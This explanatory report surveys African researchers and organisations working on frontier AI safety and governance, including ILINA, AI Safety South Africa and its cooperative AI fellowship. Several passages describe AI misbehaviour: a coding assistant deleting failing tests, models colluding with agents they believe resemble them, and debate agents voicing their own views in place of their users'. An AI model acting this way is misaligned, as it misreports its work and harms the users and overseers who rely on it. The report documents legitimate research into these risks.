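# African researchers and organisations working on frontier AI safety and governance

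## What is frontier AI safety work, and who does it in Africa?

Frontier AI safety work is research, training and policy advice that aims to prevent serious harm from the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Much of it takes place at a few institutions in the United States and Europe, as the Policy Innovation Lab, a digital-governance group at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, has pointed out. A few dozen people either do this work in Africa or are Africans doing it from posts at universities such as Oxford and Cambridge. Those in Africa are mostly in Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria.

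African researchers and organisations do not all mean the same thing by "AI safety". Some study how an AI system could contribute to thousands of deaths. Others also use the phrase to cover election disinformation, police surveillance and job losses. Who counts as part of the community depends on which definition is used.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems, which include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) defines a frontier system as a highly capable foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks) whose abilities could threaten public safety. A facial-recognition camera at a police station uses AI, but not frontier AI.

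AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. In the narrow sense, it means preventing catastrophic harm from frontier systems. For example, a safety researcher might test whether a chatbot would help someone grow a dangerous virus. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly to include security, ethical, economic and environmental harm. One of its examples is the AI-altered audio that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 elections. AI governance is the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that regulate how people build and use AI. A 2025 California law, for example, requires frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk.

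Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as a biological attack planned with an AI system's help. Ireri and colleagues repeat a common list of four routes to such a disaster: deliberate misuse, competition that pushes companies to release systems too early, accidents at organisations that build AI, and systems that themselves behave harmfully.

Ireri and colleagues compare several thresholds for "very large" harm. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The California law sets it at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and New York's RAISE Act at one hundred deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion. Ireri and colleagues define a "severe AI risk" as a material risk from frontier AI of death or grave injury to thousands of people, or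 of losses equal to 5% of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). Hundreds of billions of dollars is more than most African countries produce in a year, so a company that watched only for losses of that size could overlook the ruin of a whole economy. Under the 5% rule, a country with a GDP of $20 billion reaches the threshold at $1 billion.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. For example, a coding assistant told to make a program pass all its tests might delete the tests that fail, which follows the instruction but defeats its purpose. The harm in this case is small, but researchers worry about the same fault in systems that control more and run with less supervision.

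A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, that could cause harm. Testers start with a way the harm could happen and design the test around it. If they worry that a system could manipulate voters, a capability evaluation measures how persuasive it can be. A propensity evaluation gives it a choice of actions and records which one it takes by default. A control evaluation checks whether the safeguards still hold when the system works against them. Ireri and colleagues object that Western researchers design and validate most of these tests in Western settings, and that passing them may mean little in a Kenyan hospital.

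An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks. Governments began founding them after Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Britain's own, now called the AI Security Institute, studies cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. Segun and colleagues list others in the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada. They found none in Africa when they wrote in August 2025, and Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) noted the same gap a month later. Kenya belongs to the international network of these institutes, renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. But it had no institute of its own when Segun gave a talk summarised in the University of Cape Town's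 *AI Safety in Africa* (2025).

### Responsible AI, the larger field next door

Most Africans who work on the social effects of AI belong to a different and larger field, usually called responsible AI, which covers data rights, bias and technology for African languages. The research community Masakhane, for example, has spent years building language tools. The Deep Learning Indaba is the yearly gathering of the continent's machine-learning researchers, according to a guide from the University of Cape Town (UCT) AI Initiative. As an indication of the field's size, a South African-linked organisation with 13 staff recruited more than 150 researchers around the world for the second edition of an index that compares how countries protect human rights in their use of AI, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

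Responsible AI and frontier AI safety deal with different problems. A responsible AI researcher might study whether lending software trained on data from elsewhere treats Nigerian borrowers fairly, while a frontier safety researcher might study whether the next general-purpose model could help an attacker shut down a power grid. The lending software may be quite simple and is already causing harm, whereas the attack on the grid may never happen.

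The boundary of frontier AI safety work is blurry in practice, as Segun and colleagues show. Their introduction ties AI safety to frontier models, but they go on to discuss facial-recognition cameras in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, and police cameras in Uganda, which are not frontier systems by any usual definition. Using categories from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review of the science, they class the cameras as malicious use, which they define as the deliberate misuse of AI systems for harmful purposes, whether or not the system is a frontier one. The cameras therefore belong in the paper, but not every harm it covers is a frontier risk.

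Some people work in both fields because they think the problems are connected. Anthonio Oladimeji, who organises AI safety work in Nigeria, also builds mental-health language tools for speakers of Hausa, Yoruba and Pidgin English. Oladimeji argues that a system that uses Western texts to learn what distress looks like has absorbed the wrong values for West Africa, and that this is a problem of alignment as well as accuracy. The argument is fair for a frontier model that millions of people consult, but weaker for a small diagnostic tool, which has no aims of its own.

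Another reason is political. Oladimeji reports that talk of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, "lands poorly" with Nigerian officials, who see it as abstract and Western. Talk of losing jobs and data to foreign companies gets their attention at once. Organisers who want officials in Abuja to listen therefore have good reason to talk about both.

The institutions are few and share staff. UCT and the Global Center on AI Governance lead the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. Julius (2025) reports in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* that Jonathan Shock, the UCT mathematician who co-leads the hub, called existential risks important at its launch but said that disinformation, AI surveillance and effects on the labour market had received far less attention. A major stream of the hub's current research concerns AI harms to women and girls. But the hub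 also plans university courses in technical AI safety and workshops in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults, according to the UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*.

### Who counts, and which groups they have formed

Researchers and organisations can reasonably be counted as part of the frontier safety community if they do sustained work on the risks or governance of the most capable AI systems. This excludes groups that have held only one workshop and groups that study AI in general, however good their research.

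The ILINA Program, which Tech Policy Press describes as an AI governance organisation based in Kenya, clearly counts as a frontier AI safety organisation. *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* opens with a warning that AI could pose catastrophic risks to human safety. The programme has since planned a fifth round of fellowships, and *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists the governance topics. AI Safety South Africa also counts, since its founder, Leo Hyams, says it focuses on global catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The group appears to be changing its name to the Cape Institute for Safe AI. A donation page under that name has the same description, word for word, as an older page for AI Safety South Africa, though Hyams's own profile still uses the older name.

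Three younger groups concentrate on teaching. AI Safety East Africa and AI Safety Hub Nigeria teach technical safety and governance to beginners, and AI Safety Nigeria runs reading groups, boot camps and national summits. The Centre for AI Security and Access works on policies to give poorer countries the benefits of advanced AI without spreading its dangers. In 2026 it offered $10,000 in prizes for ways to monitor AI harms and evaluate AI safety in African communities, according to AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition*.

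Other organisations are harder to classify. The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch co-hosted a safety workshop with AI Safety South Africa in March 2026, but it is excluded because its main subject is digital government. Masakhane is a partner of the African Hub but is excluded for a similar reason. The Global Center on AI Governance is included through the hub, although its two flagship projects are about responsible AI. In 2023, the organisers of a South African workshop introduced the Equiano Institute as a new grassroots lab that would train young Africans in alignment and governance research (programme in Effective Altruism UCT, *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance*). The institute later described itself as a responsible AI lab, but it has also run a fellowship on governance and technical alignment, so it belongs in the table as a borderline member.

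"Unconfirmed" in the table marks a city or founding year for which there is no statement from the group itself.

| Group | City | Founded | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | Nairobi (its own documents confirm no address) | Unconfirmed | Research and fellowships on AI governance and catastrophic risk |
| AI Safety South Africa (also Cape Institute for Safe AI) | Cape Town | Unconfirmed | Courses, research fellowships and technical research |
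| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | Cape Town | 2025 | University research, teaching and policy advice, with a broad idea of safety |
| AI Safety East Africa | No single city; learners in several countries | 2025 | Volunteer-run introductory courses |
| AI Safety Nigeria | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Training, reading groups and summits |
| AI Safety Hub Nigeria | Unconfirmed | 2025 | Online course and a network of campus groups |
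| Centre for AI Security and Access | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Policy research on access to advanced AI and its security |
| Equiano Institute (borderline) | Unconfirmed | By 2023 | Responsible AI research, with some alignment training |

### How many people

In 2026 Oladimeji wrote that the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands", and that most of them did it alongside other work. The community's two main papers have 31 distinct authors between them, which suggests a larger number. Segun et al. has 25 authors and Ireri et al. has nine, with Cecil Abungu, Stephanie Kasaon and Jonathan Shock on both.

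That figure is too high in one way, because co-writing a white paper doesn't prove sustained work. Segun and colleagues include university researchers in Ghana, social scientists at a South African research council and an employee of the Canadian agency that helps fund the African Hub. Many of the committed authors also divide their time. The later paper lists two affiliations for seven of its nine authors. Gathoni Ireri, its first author, is a junior scholar at ILINA and a research assistant at UCT. Abungu coordinates ILINA while studying for a doctorate at Cambridge, according to LawAI, a legal research institute with which Abungu is also affiliated.

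In another way 31 is too low, because researchers and policy people signed the two papers but the organisers who run courses did not. The count leaves out four people at AI Safety South Africa (Hyams, Imaan Khadir, Tegan Green and Benjamin Sturgeon), who all appear in its *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. It also leaves out the two co-founders of AI Safety East Africa, the six-person leadership team of AI Safety Hub Nigeria, Ayuba Tuodolo of AI Safety Nigeria, and Oladimeji. Adding these 14 gives about 45, if nobody is counted twice.

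Far fewer people work mainly on frontier safety. The five ILINA authors, the four people at AI Safety South Africa and a few others such as Segun and Shock make about a dozen, and even some of these have second jobs. Oladimeji's estimate is close to right for this core but leaves out the people around it. Oladimeji partly conceded this after readers replied with names, including the Centre for AI Security and Access, which was new to Oladimeji. Oladimeji then wrote that the scene was "more alive than it appears from the outside".

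Both numbers are small compared with the world total. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 of them in technical work. A reader objected that it left out dozens of organisations, so the true total is probably higher. Forty-five Africans would be 4% of 1,100 if they all worked full time, but most work part-time. The core dozen make up about 1%, while Africa has about a sixth of the world's people.

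Many more people would like to join. AI Safety East Africa received over 150 applications in 2025, had enough volunteers to teach 40 people, and gave certificates to 22. AI Safety South Africa has run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. Its first Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ended in April 2026, accepted about 1% of applicants from around the world and had ten fellows, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The African Hub plans only 20 research places, with 15 for Honours (fourth-year) students, four for master's students and one for a doctoral student.

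## Which groups work on it in Kenya and West Africa?

The ILINA Program in Kenya is the main frontier safety group in this part of the continent. It pays young African researchers to study AI governance and catastrophic risk. AI Safety East Africa and two Nigerian groups teach beginners, mostly with volunteers. The Equiano Institute began as an alignment laboratory and later moved towards responsible AI. A university laboratory in Kumasi, Ghana, also works on responsible AI.

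### How the ILINA Program works

ILINA teaches students and recent graduates from across Africa for about three months, then supports some of them through a mentored research project. It probably began in 2022. In a call for applicants, the ILINA Program (2024) wrote that it had run a seminar and a fellowship for the previous two years. The 2025 and 2026 rounds were numbered ILINA 4.0 and 5.0, which fits that date.

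Cecil Abungu, ILINA's coordinator, is the most likely founder, though the 2024 call does not name one. The US grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded Abungu to organise a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for students and recent graduates in English-speaking Africa. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism is the view that protecting the distant future should be a moral priority. The grant page does not mention ILINA by name, but the description matches its early programme. Abungu has also lectured at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi, according to a profile at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

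ILINA's legal form is unclear. On Manifund, a website where people ask donors to fund projects, Abungu asked how to send a grant to ILINA's fiscal sponsor, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity. A fiscal sponsor receives and manages money for a project that may have no legal status of its own. Registered groups sometimes use fiscal sponsors too, so ILINA could still be registered in Kenya.

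Besides Abungu, the staff include junior research scholars such as Gathoni Ireri and Grace Chege.

ILINA's 2024 seminar ran for 12 weeks from mid-June, in person in Nairobi and online. Undergraduates could take just the seminar, while fellows, who were recent graduates hoping for a research career, went on to a project from September to November. Fellows had to work on the project for at least 20 hours a week and received a stipend from ILINA. The last step is a post or a further fellowship elsewhere, because ILINA's stated purpose in 2024 was to find talented Africans to work on large and neglected problems.

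The 2026 round kept this order but moved the seminar to April–June and the projects to August–November, and was mostly remote. *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing on the main effective altruism website, describes a governance track for people with a background in social science or the humanities and a technical track for people who can program in Python. An AI system wrote the listing, so small details may be wrong.

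### From animal welfare to AI policy

ILINA's focus has narrowed. In 2024 its fellows could work on animal welfare or pandemics as well as AI governance and technical alignment. By August 2025 its website described the programme as a platform for Africans "to learn, conduct research and take action on AI safety", and mentioned no other cause.

Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* sets out nine weeks on AI safety governance and three on research methods for the 2025 seminar. The first two weeks explain how computers and neural networks work, for people who may have studied only law or politics. The third covers whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe and whether people overstate the danger. Later classes cover audits, control over computing power, and who should pay when an AI system causes harm. One class is about whether governments need strong evidence of danger before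 they impose strict rules, or whether companies should have to show that their systems are safe.

Abungu warns fellows that most examples will come from the United States and the European Union (EU). That is reasonable for a course about existing rules, since most rules for frontier AI come from there, but it leaves fellows to work out what the material means for Africa themselves. The syllabus includes an article by Abungu and colleagues on why countries in the Global South should care about advanced AI, but only as suggested reading.

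The research questions for fellows are more directly about poorer countries. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* lists six starting points. Two are how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about the existential risks of "highly capable AI", meaning AI that can match or exceed people at almost all cognitive tasks, and how those countries could push AI development in a safer direction. The other four have no regional focus and include how existing law could help prevent a catastrophe and how to stop people from using advanced AI in large biological attacks.

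For 2026, the ILINA Program replaced these with seven areas for the governance track and put African AI policymaking first. Fellows in that area could turn test results and data on AI's effects in African countries into recommendations for governments. They could also study how US policy and geopolitics limit what African governments can do.

The second area is the influence of EU law. Countries often copy EU rules, and ILINA wants to know how a country with fewer regulators and different safety goals should adapt them. A third is threat modelling, which means working out step by step how a harm could happen in the Global South. ILINA wants models of harms that would not occur without frontier systems. This would exclude much of what the wider responsible AI field studies.

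The other four areas could come from a research institute in London or Washington:

- Legal protection for whistleblowers. A law may protect an employee who reports a danger on "reasonable belief", but it is hard to say what belief is reasonable when experts disagree about the danger.
- Tests of whether people could misuse AI for manipulation, surveillance, or biological and chemical attacks.
- AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement, and how the law should treat them.
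- Whether existing legal doctrines can deal with large-scale harm from AI, including who is liable when nobody could easily have predicted the harm.

The change from 2025 to 2026 may mean that ILINA now sees African governments less as an audience to persuade and more as one to advise. In its 2025 question, ILINA assumed that officials were not worried enough. In its 2026 text, it notes that they increasingly see a need for AI policy and offers to help them write it "in ways aligned with AI safety objectives". The word "existential" does not appear in the 2026 governance list. Leaving it out would make sense as a tactic, because talk of existential risk has put off officials in Nigeria.

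ILINA is less likely to have changed its view of the danger. The 2026 list still refers to catastrophic risks, and Abungu's request on Manifund describes the fellowship as a route into work on existential risk. The order of a list is also weak evidence of priorities. ILINA may have been writing for donors in one case and for applicants interested in African policy in the other.

### What the training has produced

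ILINA gives no totals for applicants, fellows or job placements in its calls for applicants or its request to donors. According to the 2024 call, alumni had gone on to the research fellowship at GovAI (a research centre in the United Kingdom), the AI Futures Fellowship and an Animal Advocacy Africa training programme unrelated to AI. Abungu was an adviser to the AI Futures Fellowship, according to the Cambridge profile, so that placement is weaker evidence of ILINA's reputation among people with no ties to it. On Manifund, Abungu says that alumni work at leading AI governance organisations, but names none of them.

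ILINA researchers led the 2026 paper on safety evaluations by Ireri and colleagues, and ILINA scholars have written for policy audiences abroad. Chege, for example, wrote an essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on whether sharing AI models openly would help African safety researchers. Chege summarised the argument at a webinar, and the transcript appears in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025).

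Chege uses "open access" to mean any kind of sharing, from paid access over the internet to the full release of a model. Chege agrees with supporters that sharing lets people who cannot afford to build a model use one and check it for faults, and says that African developers have already built health and education tools this way. But Chege sees two limits on how much sharing can help safety research in Africa.

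One limit is dependence on rich countries. Companies there decide alone which parts of a model to release and to whom. Their governments increasingly want to keep advanced models secret for national security, and an African country could lose access if it allied itself with a rival power. The other limit is money and infrastructure. Even a researcher with full access to a model needs specialised chips, reliable electricity and a good internet connection to study it. Companies already decide what to release, and shortages of chips and power already slow research, but losing access for political reasons is still mostly a prediction.

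### An example: Gitau's thesis on medical AI

In a law thesis at Strathmore University, *Legally Mandated Pre-Deployment Evaluations*, Gitau (2025) argues that African governments should require safety tests before hospitals and clinics use advanced AI. Abungu supervised the thesis. The acknowledgements thank Abungu but do not mention ILINA, so the thesis may not be a product of the fellowship.

Gitau starts with critical infrastructure, the systems a society cannot do without, such as power grids and hospitals. Only about a quarter of African states have officially defined theirs. In most of the sectors these states list, Gitau finds that the risks from AI closely resemble those in other regions. Medicine is where Gitau looks for risks that are specific to Africa, and the thesis identifies four:

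- **Language.** AI systems learn from very little text in most African languages, so they may mistranslate what a patient says.
- **Traditional medicine.** Many patients also take traditional remedies. A system that has no data on them may recommend a drug that reacts badly with one.
- **Genetics.** Medical datasets contain few people of African descent, and a system that learns from them may misdiagnose African patients.
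- **Tropical diseases.** Some diseases are common in Africa but rare in the data, so a system may mistake them for something else.

All four come from gaps in the training data, but Gitau treats them separately because each harms patients in a different way. A single test would therefore not catch them all. For example, a system could translate Swahili perfectly and still not recognise a tropical disease.

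Gitau, like Ireri and colleagues, argues that tests developed in rich countries would miss these faults. The case for making new tests compulsory rests on the precautionary principle, under which a government may act against a serious threat before scientists are certain about it. Under the law Gitau proposes, governments would collect local data and check developers' own safety assessments. Private companies would receive incentives to carry out independent tests, and developers would have an enforceable duty to meet safety standards that take local conditions into account.

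Gitau reviewed research, laws and policies but did not test any AI system, so the thesis gives good reasons to expect these errors but does not show how often they happen. A wrong diagnosis harms one patient at a time, so these risks would be severe in Ireri and colleagues' sense only if a health system relied on one model so heavily that the same mistake reached thousands of people. Enforcement could also be difficult, since a foreign company might withdraw its product from a small market instead of paying for special tests.

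### Volunteer teaching in East Africa and Nigeria

AI Safety East Africa is a small group founded by Immaculate Odwera and Mercy Kyalo. It had 22 graduates in 2025, and its learners that year came from at least six countries, including Kenya, Ethiopia and Sudan. Several learners began promising research projects during the course, but the group said in early 2026 that it lacked the staff and money to help complete them. The founders had paid for everything themselves and warned that the group might become inactive.

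AI Safety Nigeria also depends on volunteers. Its founder, Ayuba Tuodolo, leads a small team that includes a fellowships manager at Effective Altruism South Africa and a community builder for Effective Altruism Nigeria. According to AI Safety Nigeria's *Learn & Launch*, the group organised Nigeria's first AI safety summit, where the head of the government's information technology agency gave the main speech. In December 2025 it held the first session of Learn & Launch, a planned monthly series of training and mentoring for beginners, and it had recently started reading groups at two universities.

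The group's study cohorts discuss alignment, failures of human oversight and catastrophic risk with researchers, officials and other professionals, most of whom are new to these ideas. It has published no figures on attendance or on what participants did afterwards. It was still active in mid-2026, when AI Safety Nigeria had an online registration form for a reading group. Applicants state on the form how much they already know about AI safety and, if they are students or changing careers, which career path they want to follow.

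AI Safety Hub Nigeria calls itself the country's central AI safety organisation, although AI Safety Nigeria, a separate organisation, does much of the same work. The Hub's *Building Africa's Pipeline Into Global AI Safety* describes student-led groups at Nigerian universities and a free four-week online course called APEx, which includes help with applications to fellowships abroad.

Much of this still seems to be a plan. One part of the website advertises more than six university groups, but another gives four to six as the target for the first year. In May 2026 the AI Safety Hub Nigeria page for APEx still had the heading "Applications Opening Soon". The group was also seeking funding for its first year.

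### The Equiano Institute

The Equiano Institute started in about 2023 as a proposal for an alignment laboratory in Africa. Its founders wanted to train researchers and study models for African languages, most of which have little digital text. They also planned to work on mechanistic interpretability, which means finding out how a model's internal parts produce its answers. Abungu was one of two advisers. Manifund's *AI Alignment Research Lab for Africa* shows that the project received about 2% of the money it asked for.

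Jonas Kgomo, who led the project, reported that more than 40 researchers, including a few high-school students, had joined within 30 days. Anton Makiievskyi, who commented on the proposal, liked the idea of training Africans but doubted that a new laboratory was the most efficient way to do it, and suggested scholarships or a targeted search for talent instead. Kgomo replied that training was the main part of the project and that Equiano was building a grassroots community, which would be less work than opening a laboratory.

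By the time Kgomo was calling Equiano a responsible AI lab, it had also trained United Nations diplomats for negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy, and was developing a test of how well AI models handle different languages and cultures. All its research was voluntary. The description of Equiano's fellowship reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *The AI Governance Fellowship* (2024) is about the fairness and integrity of AI in the Global South and does not mention catastrophic risk.

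Equiano still exists at least as an affiliation, but there is no clear sign that it has run a training programme since 2024. The Civic Tech Field Guide listed its fellowship as active in October 2024. Joanna Wiaterek gave Equiano as an affiliation on the paper by Segun and colleagues in August 2025. In September 2026 the Pulitzer Center's page *Jonas Kgomo* still listed Kgomo as the institute's founder and director, but mentioned no current fellowship. Kgomo was also developing a separate project on the future of work in Kenya.

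### Ghana, and the regions with no known group

The Responsible AI Lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology (KNUST) in Kumasi is better established, but frontier safety is not its main subject. IDRC, the Canadian agency that funds the lab, lists its aims in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Lab* as training local researchers, with a focus on women, and applying AI to fields such as medicine and farming. According to MyJoyOnline's *The Road to Approval*, the lab also helped shape Ghana's national AI strategy, beginning with a meeting of experts on AI ethics in March 2022.

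The link between KNUST's Responsible AI Lab and the safety community is the 2025 paper by Segun and colleagues. The lab's scientific director, Jerry John Kponyo, and three other KNUST researchers co-wrote it. KNUST has more authors on the paper than any other West African institution, but one paper is not a research programme on catastrophic risk. The lab's *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo Champions Responsible AI at Tech in Ghana Event* reports that he spoke about responsible development at the event in Kumasi and said that AI could be worth at least $20 billion to Ghana.

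KNUST also provides one of the few connections to French-speaking Africa. According to MyJoyOnline, its responsible AI project has satellite laboratories at Cheikh Anta Diop University in Senegal and in Cabo Verde, where the official language is Portuguese.

No group in francophone or North Africa is known to run a sustained programme on frontier AI risk, though AI Safety East Africa has learners and teachers from Sudan. Language is probably part of the reason. Open Philanthropy's grant to Abungu was for students from English-speaking countries, and the courses in Kenya and Nigeria use English reading lists. The English-speaking safety community could also miss a small group that worked only in French or Arabic.

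## Which groups work on it in South Africa?

Most South African work on frontier AI safety is done by two organisations in Cape Town. AI Safety South Africa trains people and researches the risks of advanced AI, and it uses "safety" mainly in the narrow sense. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, at the University of Cape Town (UCT), uses the word broadly and studies harms such as disinformation and the online abuse of women.

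### From a student society to AI Safety South Africa

Effective Altruism UCT, the University of Cape Town's student chapter of the effective altruism movement, ran the earliest events. In 2021 it held an online panel on AI safety with four guest speakers. The invitation described aligned AI as a key cause for securing humanity's long-term future (Effective Altruism UCT, 2021). Claude Formanek, one of the two moderators, has been part of the Cape Town community ever since.

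In 2023 the society organised the first South African workshop on AI safety and governance, at IndabaX South Africa, a national offshoot of the Deep Learning Indaba. Effective Altruism UCT listed three talks. Jonas Kgomo, founder of the Equiano project, surveyed AI safety work in Africa. Zainab Chirwa, a final-year law student who chaired the society, spoke about AI governance in Africa. Benjamin Sturgeon, a former machine learning engineer, introduced technical safety research. He was then trying to measure how much agency AI systems have when they learn by trial and error.

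Sturgeon later became strategic director of AI Safety South Africa, and Formanek became research manager of its fellowship. The group seems to have started as "AI Safety Cape Town", since an older Manifund profile lists Hyams as co-founder and head of operations under that name. Hyams is now executive director.

By mid-2025 the group was also teaching outside Cape Town. AI Safety South Africa (2025) invited applications for 12-week courses in alignment and governance, which people could take online or in Cape Town, Stellenbosch, Johannesburg and Pretoria. A third course, on the economic impact of AI, ran for ten weeks online and in Cape Town.

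AI Safety South Africa's meetings are much smaller than its courses. Fifteen people attended an end-of-year gathering, according to its *Community Update & Lightning Talks* (2025). One speaker, Brendon Chikavanga, talked about changing a language model's behaviour by editing a single "thought". Another, Karabo Mokoena, argued that South Africa should borrow parts of the EU's AI Act without copying it. According to its *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, the group has also hosted a site for a weekend competition run by Apart, in which teams build safety tools and tests.

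The group's own research is about how to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. The most worrying abilities, such as working alone for days towards a harmful goal, take the most work to test, because someone has to build each long task and measure how well people do it. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, by Brown, Du Toit, Hyams and a fourth author, proposes looking for simpler abilities that appear first, and suggests persistence, dexterity and adaptability. If this is right, easier tests of these abilities could give early warning that a model will soon be able to act on its own. The paper appeared in 2025 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

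In an appeal to donors, AI Safety South Africa credited Hyams with helping at least ten people move into AI safety, including a fellow of MATS, a well-known research training programme. Some of them might have moved anyway, and the group had a reason to present its record favourably.

The group appears to have changed its name from AI Safety South Africa to Cape Institute for Safe AI. The donation pages *Cape Institute for Safe AI* and *AI Safety South Africa* list the same fiscal sponsor, Ashgro. But there is no known announcement of the change, and the group's partners were still using the older name in June 2026.

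### The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship

AI Safety South Africa's largest project so far is a research fellowship in cooperative AI. This field studies how AI systems can work with each other and with people to everyone's benefit, and what happens when they work against each other. For example, if two companies each use an AI agent to negotiate a contract, the agents might fail to reach a deal that would suit both sides. They might also cooperate in ways that harm others, such as by keeping prices high for customers.

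According to UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025), the fellowship covered three areas: how to stop AI systems from colluding dangerously, how AI could help groups of people solve problems together, and "gradual disempowerment", the worry that people could lose control over their societies little by little as they hand decisions to AI. Applicants could also propose their own topic.

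The programme ran from January to April 2026. After an opening retreat, fellows worked on their projects with a senior researcher abroad as mentor and with research managers in Cape Town. The programme ended with an evening of talks and posters at UCT for more than 80 guests. AI Safety South Africa had hoped for 12 to 15 fellows but had ten.

The ten fellows came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are in Africa, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which helped fund and direct the research. The eight mentors it names all work at institutions outside Africa. They include Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University, Michiel Bakker of MIT and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. The fellowship therefore brought international research to Cape Town more than it trained Africans. This was partly deliberate, because the organisers wanted Cape Town to become a global centre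 for AI safety, open to researchers who struggle to get visas elsewhere.

#### Do AI systems cooperate with systems like themselves?

One fellow, Akash Kundu, studied whether AI models cooperate more when they believe the other player resembles them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

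The calculation changes if the other player is likely to make the same choice. Suppose it does so with probability *p* and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* points on average and defecting is worth 1 point, so cooperating is better when *p* is more than one half. Kundu and colleagues prove that the same threshold makes cooperation the only stable outcome in their version of the game.

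Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. Causal decision theorists object that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so defecting is better even against an exact copy. Evidential decision theorists reply that a player who cooperates has good evidence that its copy will cooperate too.

The experiment gave nine models similarity scores from 0% to 100% and asked each model ten times at each score what it would do. With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and its reasoning was causal. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and went back to defecting above that, which is hard to explain with either theory.

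The researchers also told five of the models where the score came from. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores when the score was based on random coin tosses or die rolls. An attacker could exploit this by telling an agent that it is dealing with a close relative.

Models also overestimated how alike they were. When the researchers measured similarity by comparing answers to a very hard exam, the answers differed so much that the models almost always defected. When each model instead judged the similarity itself from another's answers and reasoning, it usually gave a high score, and the average payoff rose from 1.02 points to 1.62. The models were no more alike than before, so they were cooperating because of inflated scores.

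Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could also use this kind of cooperation against their users. The experiments used single rounds of simple games and mostly cheaper models, so more capable systems may behave differently in real negotiations.

#### Can an AI agent speak for a person?

Two other fellows, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, worked with Formanek, Bakker and Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation on a public website for debates between AI agents. Each agent represents a human user. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe how it works:

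1. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views.
2. At intervals the user has chosen, it looks through the open debates and joins those where it thinks it knows the user's views well enough.
3. It writes an opinion for the user. It may also propose a statement that the whole group could accept.
4. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and a voting rule that compares them in pairs picks the winner.
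5. The user can correct the notes, the opinion or the ranking at any time, and the website then recalculates the result.

The website had hosted 140 debates and 2,404 opinions when the team analysed it. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649, where 1 means practically the same text. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

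The language model probably gave its own view of the topic instead of the user's. But only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who agree to be interviewed may already hold more distinctive views, so the comparison is at most suggestive.

Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the website ever revised one, even though the site emailed them every week about something their agent had done. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted. But if they weren't checking, agents could misrepresent thousands of people in a public consultation while making participation look high, a danger that Low and colleagues also raise.

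Neither project is about Africa. Both ask general questions about advanced AI and could have come from a laboratory in Boston or London.

### The workshop at Stellenbosch

AI Safety South Africa and the Policy Innovation Lab held a joint workshop at Stellenbosch University on 27 March 2026, where the fellows presented their unfinished work. Besides Kundu, Low and Duys, the speakers included Omer Ebead, who studies how one AI agent can exploit others, and Yves Bicker, who uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to study helpful tendencies in AI systems.

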